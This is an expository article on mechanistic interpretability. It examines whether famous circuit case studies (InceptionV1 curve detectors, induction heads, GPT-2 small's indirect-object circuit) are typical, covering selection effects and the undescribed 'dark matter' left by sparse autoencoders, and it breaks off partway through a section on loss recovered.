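# Whether celebrated circuit case studies represent typical neural network computation

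## What is a circuit, and what did the famous case studies find?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network follows from the numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers automatically, so a network can do a task well without its builders knowing how. The field took shape around 2020 in work on image classifiers and soon moved on to language models. Much of its reputation rests on a few examples in which researchers claim to have found and checked the procedure. The best known are a family of neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, a pair of attention heads that continue repeated sequences in language models, and a group of 26 attention heads that supplies the right name at the end of a sentence in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Researchers disagree about whether these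 examples show how networks usually work or only how their most easily understood parts work.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In InceptionV1, that function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. InceptionV1 is also a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. This lets a single curve detector respond to its curve wherever it appears.

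In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that many neurons in InceptionV1 stand for one thing, but others do not. One late neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no common property that might explain the mixture. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

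For this reason the essay takes the feature as its basic unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally as a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. The combination is sometimes a single neuron but often several. In InceptionV1, a neuron in one of the middle layers detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car neuron, because the weights spread the car feature across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

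Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and explained it by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish the two, and the network saves neurons for other work. Superposition makes it harder to understand the network by inspecting neurons one at a time.

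### The claims behind the programme

Olah and colleagues based their programme on three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They compared the list with Theodor Schwann's 1839 list of claims about cells, whose third item, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong.

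The evidence was stronger for the first two claims than for universality. The first two were based on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and on several circuits traced through their weights. For universality, the essay had only what it described as anecdotal evidence that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, appeared in several image models.

A circuit, as the term is now used, is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a specified behaviour. In the work on InceptionV1, the components are features and the connections are individual weights that researchers can inspect. In most work on language models, the components are whole attention heads. These are coarser units, so a circuit can correctly show how the heads are connected without fully explaining how each head works.

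### Transformers and ablation

GPT-2 small and its successors are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The list begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer reads from it and adds its output back. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

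Two kinds of component write to the stream. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to and including that one, and it attends most to the positions whose keys match the query. It then takes a value from those positions and writes it into the stream at the current position. Heads in later layers can read what earlier heads have written, so heads form chains, and circuit research on language models has largely consisted of tracing these chains.

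Researchers trace circuits mainly by ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then run the rest of the model as usual. If the behaviour gets worse, the component was contributing to it. If researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it under that test.

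### Curve detectors

The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in one preferred orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the neuron's activation falls and that of the next neuron in the family rises. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the activations.

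Researchers can trace how the network builds its curve detectors. The first layers contain edge detectors of a kind that nearly all image models learn. Later layers combine these into detectors for oriented lines and for small, rough curves, and mixed3b combines those into full curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier neuron to a later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. An arch rises on the left, flattens at the top and falls on the right, so a neuron that detects arches has positive weights from rising-line detectors on the left of its grid, from horizontal-line detectors at the top and from falling-line detectors on the right. The neuron adds up evidence that the line runs in the right direction at each point along the arch.

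The rough, early curve detectors in the preceding layer connect to the full curve detectors by the same principle. Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early detector to a full one with the same orientation, and the positive weights traced the curve. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation were negative all along it. The other nine neurons in the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated. The account is so short in large part because an explanation of one neuron also covers these nine.

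The strongest evidence that the account is right comes from rebuilding the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, following their description of the algorithm. The resulting curve neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, which would have been hard to achieve if the researchers had misread the original weights.

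The neurons' behaviour on real photographs is less tidy. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and compared their labels with the responses of a single neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve in the expected orientation. But it fired in only about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and the labeller had noticed no curve in many of the images that produced weak activations. Weighting each activation by its size, the researchers calculated that 55% of the neuron's total output came from curves and imperfect curves. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and supported this by showing that many of the images labelled as having no curve did contain faint ones. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the account of much of the neuron's everyday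 activity depends on an argument about what the labeller missed.

The description had other limitations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. *Zoom In* mentions that the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors. The family of detectors also had two large gaps in its range of orientations, partly filled by neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations.

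*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined those gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and were not apparent from individual neurons. So the most closely examined family of neurons in the field was incomplete, and some of the missing detectors were combinations of neurons, which the original method was least able to find.

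### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. Researchers first worked out the mechanism in toy transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, then looked for it in full language models.

Suppose a story introduces a character as "Tessa Quine" and reaches "Tessa" again some paragraphs later, and for simplicity that each name is one token. The model can predict "Quine" by finding the earlier "Tessa" and copying the next word. An attention head has no direct way to attend to the token after a match, so the model uses two heads in different layers.

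1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of "Quine". It attends one place back and writes into the residual stream there a record that the preceding token was "Tessa".
2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second "Tessa". Its query amounts to a search for any position that carries such a record, and the key at "Quine" matches.
3. The induction head copies "Quine" from that position and raises its logit as the next token.

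The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, because until it has run, nothing at the position of "Quine" shows which token came before it. The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it can be tested on random text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on strings of 100 random tokens, each string repeated once, which gave the heads no grammar or meaning to exploit. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and also pushes the prediction towards that token. Two of the heads they had already picked out for other reasons met both criteria, and both were among the five heads in the model that attended most strongly in this pattern.

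Induction heads carry out a general operation that can serve many behaviours, whereas the other two examples are each tied to a particular subject matter. The same heads reappear in the third case, where they have a different use.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues set out to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI), from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of sentences of this form. A short rule can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

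To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the prediction. One head at a time, they replaced what the head sent along a direct path with what it would have sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured how far the logit difference (the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John") fell. After finding the heads that acted on the model's output, they looked for the heads that acted on those, and so on back towards the input.

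The model first detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and output its position. Induction heads produce the same information in two steps. First, a previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The induction heads at the second "John" then match that information and attend to "went". In ordinary text, this would lead the model to predict "went" again, but later heads in the IOI circuit use the output to identify "John" as a repeat and locate its first occurrence. The researchers did not establish how the heads encode that position.

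Next, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence, John) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal that the name is repeated, and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The signal carries both the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues substituted signals from altered sentences and found that position had more than twice the effect of the name. When they reversed both signals, the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

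The name-mover heads act last, also at "to". They attend mainly to "Mary", because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. They copy names in general, not just in this sentence. When the researchers simulated the three name movers attending to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

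The circuit also has two classes of heads that one would not expect from the short rule. Negative name movers attend to names much as the name movers do, but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues guessed that this might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name movers do little copying until the name movers are ablated. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over.

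| Class of head | Heads | Where it acts | What it mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies from head to head |

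Three of the heads in the table, one duplicate-token head and two induction heads, have diffuse attention patterns, and the researchers called them "fuzzy".

The circuit's size depends on what is counted. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the circuit's 26 heads are about 18% of the 144 total. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to the circuit only at the position where it contributes. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one makes the circuit sound much more compact.

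Neither figure includes the MLPs, which the researchers left running in all their main experiments while they studied only attention. In a preliminary check, the model still did the task well after they ablated any single MLP other than the first. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first, it could not do the task at all. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route names through the model, but not what the MLPs contribute. Within those limits, it was to the researchers' knowledge the most detailed explanation yet of a complete behaviour in a transformer language model.

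### Three meanings of "typical"

People who ask whether these examples are typical may mean any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

An example can be typical of a model's behaviours. GPT-2 small can continue a recipe, a football report or computer code, and choosing which of two names completes a sentence is a tiny part of what it does. Wang and colleagues picked this task partly because a simple algorithm solves it. The IOI circuit is typical in this sense if other behaviours, chosen without regard to how neat they look, would also break down into a modest number of components whose roles a person can name.

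An example can also be typical of the computation inside one model, compared with everything else the same network does, often on the same input. That includes the MLPs that the IOI study left intact, the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, and the many small weights into the curve detectors. *Zoom In* makes this kind of claim when it calls understandable neurons, or understandable directions, "the typical case". *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article, addresses the concern that the method might reach only features that are highly intuitive to begin with. It describes a family of fifteen InceptionV1 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which the researchers had not expected to find. The family is good evidence that a surprising feature can still make sense on inspection, but it doesn't show how much of the network is like that.

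An example can also be typical of networks in general, which is the universality claim. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, so there was more initial evidence that they were typical in this sense than there was for a circuit traced only in GPT-2 small.

A circuit can be typical in one sense but not in another. Curve detectors might appear in every image model yet account for only a small part of what each model computes. The IOI circuit might represent how GPT-2 small handles most simple tasks, while a larger model might do the IOI task differently. Wang and colleagues wrote that a close study of one narrow task turns up phenomena "likely to be found in broader circumstances". "Broader circumstances" could mean other tasks in GPT-2 small or other models, and testing each would require different experiments.

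## How were the studied behaviours chosen?

Researchers did not pick the curve detectors, the induction heads or the IOI circuit at random from the things that networks do. There were also few finished cases. When the IOI paper came out, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. With so few cases, how representative they are depends heavily on why researchers picked them. Researchers wrote fairly openly about their reasons, which differ from case to case.

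### Why these three

*Curve Detectors* describes a field divided over whether neurons track anything meaningful. Some researchers had reported neurons for eyes, heads and cars, and others thought those reports mistaken. Cammarata and his colleagues hoped to persuade sceptics that at least one such feature, the curve detector, exists. Both camps accepted that the first layer of an image model contains edge detectors, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Curves were also practical to study, because a computer can draw them at any radius and orientation, which allows thorough testing. The detectors sit only a few layers deep, so researchers can trace every connection back to the image. Olah and colleagues conceded that curve detectors are the sort of feature one might guess at in advance, and that it is no surprise that people can understand them.

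An easy case suits that purpose. One well-tested family of neurons is enough to show that a network contains some meaningful features past its first layer, but it is much weaker evidence of how many other neurons are like those in the family.

The researchers who found induction heads chose a model first and discovered the behaviour by studying it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started from the simplest transformers they could build, with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because attention alone allowed an elegant mathematical treatment and partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs, which they called a major weakness of the work. They then measured how strongly each second-layer head in one such model read from each first-layer head. Most pairs had almost no connection, and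 the exceptions all involved a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. This left a mystery the researchers called "fairly narrowly scoped", and the second-layer heads that read from that first-layer head turned out to be the induction heads.

Elhage and colleagues studied induction because it was the main way this small model used its two layers, not because it looked easy. They had already selected for simple behaviours by removing the MLPs and most of the depth, which left the model little room for anything more complicated.

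They also considered a selection effect in their own study. They had chosen these heads for their strong connections to the first layer, then used the same connections as evidence for the induction mechanism, which might look circular. They answered that a strong connection could have had any effect. These connections made the heads match identical tokens, as the theory required, and selecting for strength did not guarantee this, so the test was still fair.

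Wang and colleagues said they chose IOI because the task is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they explained that they wanted to study a real language model, with all its other behaviours present as distractions, because most end-to-end explanations until then had been of toy models. This choice of model made their job harder, but they hoped for evidence that interpreting large models "wasn't doomed".

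The IOI researchers chose a task that they expected to be easier to interpret. They reasoned that an algorithm with discrete steps is more likely to leave discrete components in the network, and that a single circuit is more likely to account for most of the behaviour. They called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They judged IOI "probably unrepresentative" both of how easy interpretation is in general and of the behaviours that people might want to understand. They suspected that most behaviours of language models consist of huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb spread over many components. They had met something like this in their own circuit when they tried to explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

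### What the filters leave out

The IOI study used the most explicit set of requirements of the three. Each made the experiments easier, and each kept some behaviours out.

| Requirement | What it makes easier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token answer | The behaviour is over in one prediction | Summaries, plans and arguments that unfold over many words |
| One obvious wrong answer | The logit difference gives a single score | Questions with many acceptable answers |
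| Fixed templates | Researchers can change a name and hold the rest still | Behaviours that depend on varied wording and context |
| Small model | Researchers can test every head | Abilities that only larger models have |
| High accuracy | Averages describe a mechanism that works | Half-learned abilities and systematic errors |
| An algorithm a person can guess | There is a hypothesis to test from the start | Masses of weak associations, and procedures nobody would think of |

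Suppose someone asks a model to make a curt email friendlier. The answer is dozens of tokens long, thousands of different rewrites would be acceptable, and no short rule describes how to produce one. The request fails at least three of the requirements, but it is much closer to what people use language models for than choosing between Mary and John is.

Some of the requirements mainly make measurement easier. For example, there is no obvious reason why a behaviour with a one-token answer should have a neater circuit. But requiring an algorithm that a person can guess selects directly for neatness, which is the quality in dispute.

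Comparing the correct name with only one wrong answer also narrows what the circuit explains. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference ignores nearly all of the rest. When Wang and colleagues ablated a component, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removed information about which name to write but could preserve information that a name should come next. Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names much better than it explains why the model writes a name at all.

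Templates can make individual components look more specialised than they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, points out that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. A head that does five jobs will appear to do one if every test sentence calls for the same job. Wang and colleagues saw some evidence of this when they found induction heads doing something other than continuing a repeated sequence.

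An average accuracy of 99.3% can also hide failures that cluster on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* ran the model on every sentence that fits one group of the original templates with the original names, places and objects, about nine million sentences. The model failed on a group of names large enough to be worth reporting, and for "Lisa" it did not do the task at all. A circuit averaged over the whole set will not explain these failures. A reader commenting on the IOI team's post noted that explaining good performance is not enough for someone who wants to understand failures.

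### The sampling argument

The objection from selection concerns what readers can infer from the published circuits as a set, even if every one of them is correct.

Call a behaviour clean if a modest number of nameable components explains it. Let *p* be the share of all behaviours that are clean, *a* the chance that a clean behaviour ends up as a published case study, and *b* the same chance for a behaviour that is not clean. Then

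share of published cases that are clean = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, 100 of which have clean circuits. If researchers publish half of those 100 and 2% of the other 900, the literature will contain 50 clean cases and 18 others, so about 74% of published cases will be clean. Someone who knew the model only through the literature would think most of its behaviours had clean circuits, when only 10% do.

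The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 25 in this example, and not on how many papers appear. If researchers published twice as much of everything, the proportion would stay at 74%. The argument also runs in reverse. Suppose that a reader finds 74% of published cases clean and wants to know how common clean behaviours are in the model:

| How many times likelier a clean behaviour is to reach print | Share of all behaviours that are clean |
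|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 74% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Nobody knows which row describes mechanistic interpretability. Researchers publish some attempts that produced no clean account, such as work on how models recall facts, so *b* is not zero. If *b* were zero, every published case would be clean whatever the value of *p*, and the literature would show only that clean circuits exist.

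The argument therefore cannot show that clean circuits are rare, and the evidence doesn't show that most computation is tidy either. To estimate *p*, researchers would have to list behaviours before knowing which were tractable, try to explain all of them and report every result.

Wang and colleagues picked IOI because they expected it to be neat, but they still found backup heads, heads that lower the right answer's score, and a circuit that failed the hardest of their own tests. So tasks chosen without regard to simplicity probably have messier circuits on average. This is a guess, and one circuit cannot show how much messier they are.

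### An attempt to count the failures

Case studies seldom report how many attempts failed. One exception is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic offered to customers. The study dropped several of the IOI filters by using a much larger model and ordinary prompts, including requests for rhyming poems, and by not requiring a fixed wrong answer.

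Their method traces one prompt at a time. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features that often stand for concepts a person can recognise. For each prompt, they then build an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They prune its weak connections and group related features by hand. For example, when the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". They check such a path by altering its features in the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

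Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in the paper all come from these successes, and they called their cases "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Even in the successful cases, they wrote, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

That quarter is not a reliable estimate of *p*, because the researchers chose the prompts, judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and warned that the figure was hard to pin down. A bigger problem is that a failed attempt could mean either that the model has no tidy mechanism for that prompt or that it has one the method cannot detect. The replacement features never reproduce the original MLPs exactly, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. The same problem arose with the poems. In about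 half of those they examined, the researchers found features for a rhyming word before the model had begun the line that would end in it. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or their dictionary lacked the right features.

The second explanation is sometimes correct. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* showed that at least some of the gaps in the curve detector family came from the researchers' tools. Some behaviours that now look messy may become clearer in the same way, but this is no reason to assume that most will.

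### Did the researchers cherry-pick?

The researchers stated their selection criteria, and the IOI team volunteered that its task was unrepresentative, so these studies are poorly described as cherry-picking in the usual sense of trying many cases and concealing the failures. The weaker charge, that general claims went further than the sample could support, has some merit. Olah and colleagues relied on long experience, not a count of successes and failures, when they called understandable neurons or directions "the typical case". The IOI paper met a related complaint in peer review. A commenter on the team's post quoted the conference's programme chairs, who asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated or poorly supported claims.

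In one of several replies from circuit researchers, Olah and colleagues defended small targets as necessary for rigour. They argued that it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, whereas a claim about a tiny subgraph can be tested by editing its weights and checking the predicted effect. They accepted that such claims are narrow, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a model's overall behaviour down into statements about circuits. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't answer the sampling argument because it assumes that the rest of the network breaks down in that way, which is the point in dispute.

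Elhage and colleagues were looking for recurring patterns, which can be important even if they are first found in an artificially simple model. They reported that large models form many induction heads, built in the same way as in the toy model. The IOI researchers added better evidence because they came across induction heads while tracing how a model picks a name, so a preference for tidy cases cannot explain why the heads turned up. This supports the claim that induction heads are common, but leaves open whether the components around them are equally clear.

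Researchers also point to discoveries that no one would have guessed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a surprising family of neurons that researchers came across while systematically characterising the early layers of InceptionV1, which is closer to a survey than to a hand-picked case. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. So the guessable-algorithm filter has exceptions. Both examples still satisfy most of the other filters, since one comes from the first few layers of an image model and the other from a small network trained on exact arithmetic.

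### Exemplars need not be typical

The famous cases can also be valuable regardless of how common they are. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability with the early fields described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which researchers do not yet agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn gave exemplars a central place in his account of what holds a mature field together. Exemplars are the solved problems that students work through in textbooks and laboratories, and from them students learn to see a new problem as resembling one they have already solved.

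Kuhn's illustration comes from mechanics. Galileo studied balls rolling down slopes and learned to see a pendulum as a similar case. Huygens then treated a swinging solid body as a collection of Galileo's simple pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli extended the approach to water flowing out of a tank. An ideal pendulum is very different from most moving things, but it is a valuable example because the method for solving it also worked on later problems.

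A researcher can defend the IOI circuit without claiming that it is typical, because others learned from it how to work backwards from the output, swap in activations from altered sentences, and check a proposed circuit by ablating everything else. The useful test is whether those techniques succeed on behaviours less like IOI.

Kuhn also saw a danger in this way of learning. A community that shares exemplars comes to see the problems it can expect to solve as the ones worth attempting, and it may neglect important problems that do not fit the pattern. The IOI team ended its post by inviting readers to find more algorithmic tasks that GPT-2 small can do, and linked to criteria for choosing them. That was sensible advice for newcomers who needed a problem they could finish. But if the field follows it, each new circuit will have passed through the same filters as the first, and researchers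 will learn little more from a growing list of successes than they did from the original about the behaviours those filters exclude.

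## How much of a network's computation remains undescribed?

Every published circuit could be correct and still describe only a small part of what its network does. Researchers call the rest dark matter, after the matter that astronomers can detect only through its effects. They use the term for several things. Some features may be so rare that no sparse autoencoder has extracted them. Every autoencoder also leaves an error, which is the part of an activation that its features fail to reconstruct. And circuits leave out components whose individual contributions are small, even if those contributions add up to a large total.

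Each of these must be measured separately, and a figure for one is little help in estimating the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found that even the published figures for autoencoder error measure several different quantities and are not interchangeable. So nobody can say that researchers have described, for example, 60% of a language model.

### Features too rare to find

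Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, argued in a short July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that models may have many rare features that have not been found. A sparse autoencoder trained by his team had found 13 million features in Anthropic's model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If they all have features, the model would have at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found. Applied to all 13 million, that ratio would give more than a billion features.

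Chris Olah also noted that Claude could identify him, though the team was a long way from extracting a feature for him. The model might also have many features for particular passages it has memorised, and these would almost never be active. Olah thought that such rare features could be the vast majority, though less important because they are uncommon. He compared the autoencoder to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars, while better telescopes show fainter ones. Even so, a large fraction of features may remain impossible to extract unless the method becomes orders of magnitude more efficient.

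Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting, and the estimate is about as tentative as that. Its weakest step is inferring features from knowledge. A model that can answer questions about a coffee shop must store the information somewhere, but it need not have a feature for that shop. It could combine features for the neighbourhood, for coffee and for the words in the name. The argument also extends a ratio from the streets of one city to everything else the model knows.

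Even if Olah's count of features is right, we cannot infer from it how much computation is missing, because that also depends on how often the features are active. Suppose a network has 100 times as many undiscovered features as known ones. If each undiscovered feature is active a hundredth as often as a known one, equal numbers of known and undiscovered features are active on an average token. If each is active only a ten-thousandth as often, one undiscovered feature is active for every hundred known ones.

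The features that autoencoders find vary widely in how much they activate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) added up how strongly each feature fired across many autoencoders. In the median autoencoder, 3.3% of the features accounted for half of the total activation, and 26.6% accounted for 90%. If undiscovered features continue this pattern, a billion of them might add little to the average prediction, but one of them could still decide the answer to a question about a particular coffee shop.

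### What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Reconstruction error is the difference between an activation and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained:

fraction unexplained = average squared length of the error / average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

The dictionaries that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, according to figures collected in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. That leaves up to 35% unexplained, on a scale where a perfect autoencoder leaves 0% and one that always outputs the mean activation leaves 100%.

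Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error falls predictably as the dictionary grows, but levels off above zero. They speculated that activations contain some dense component, like random noise, that no sparse set of features can capture. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the remaining error.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" used published autoencoders for three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix on 150,000 of these to predict the autoencoder's error from the activation, then tested it on the rest. If the error consists of features missing from the autoencoder's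 dictionary, a matrix should predict much of it, because each missing feature is a direction in the activation and a matrix can pick out directions.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with a simple linear formula accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in size. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Random noise would not show these patterns, so at least part of the error is structure that the autoencoders consistently miss.

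Larger dictionaries may not remove the part of the error that the matrix could not predict. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, when dictionaries had more features but the same number active at once, the predictable part of the error shrank while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues suspected that the unpredictable part does not consist of undiscovered features. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automatic score. These differences are modest. The roughly constant size of the unpredictable part across dictionaries is better evidence, though this pattern held less well in other layers.

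The unpredictable error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A more powerful way of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. Autoencoders on the preceding components of the network could predict up to about 10% of the total error, so some of it may be easier to understand when researchers consider several layers together.

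Later work has cast doubt on the measure itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In many transformers, a few entries in the residual stream take enormous values at a few tokens, almost regardless of the text. As a result, a single direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so a high score is little evidence that it reconstructs everything else well.

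Suppose that 99.9% of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and that the autoencoder explains all of it but misses a third of the remaining 0.1%, where most of the information about the text lies. Only about 0.03% of the total variance is unexplained, so the researchers can report that they have explained 99.97%. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were much like this example. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested this way, between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction was unexplained.

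To address this, they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so better training does not eliminate the problem. Some published dictionaries are less affected than these. In one recent set for Google's Gemma models, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported figure, and some other developers rescale activations in ways that greatly reduce the effect.

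In the same study, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most influential features had no close match in another run. For 50 features picked at random, the number would have been only 19 to 27. Removing the dominant direction made the top features much more repeatable, but the match rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. Many of the features that count towards variance explained may therefore reflect only one of several possible ways to divide up the activations.

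A high share of variance explained does not show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m, a small language model, with autoencoders trained on a copy that still had its random starting weights. Both sets explained about the same share of the variance. Random weights compute nothing useful, so we cannot judge from variance explained alone how much of a useful computation we understand.

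There is also no single figure for a whole model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the error varies substantially between layers, although researchers had fitted the standard scaling law at only one layer of GPT-4. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained share on the study's own prompts ran from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. That study traced circuits made of autoencoder features and, following common practice, added the error back at every layer to keep the model's output unchanged. A circuit traced this way can seem to reproduce the behaviour completely, because the model still receives the part of the activation that no feature describes, which is about half at layer 22.

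### Share of loss recovered

Researchers also judge an explanation by how well the model predicts text when only the explained part is left. A language model's loss is the penalty it receives for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. To score an autoencoder, researchers replace the real activations with its reconstructions and see how far the loss rises. They then compare the rise with what happens when they ablate the activations altogether:

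share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the explanation) / (loss after ablation − loss of the full model).

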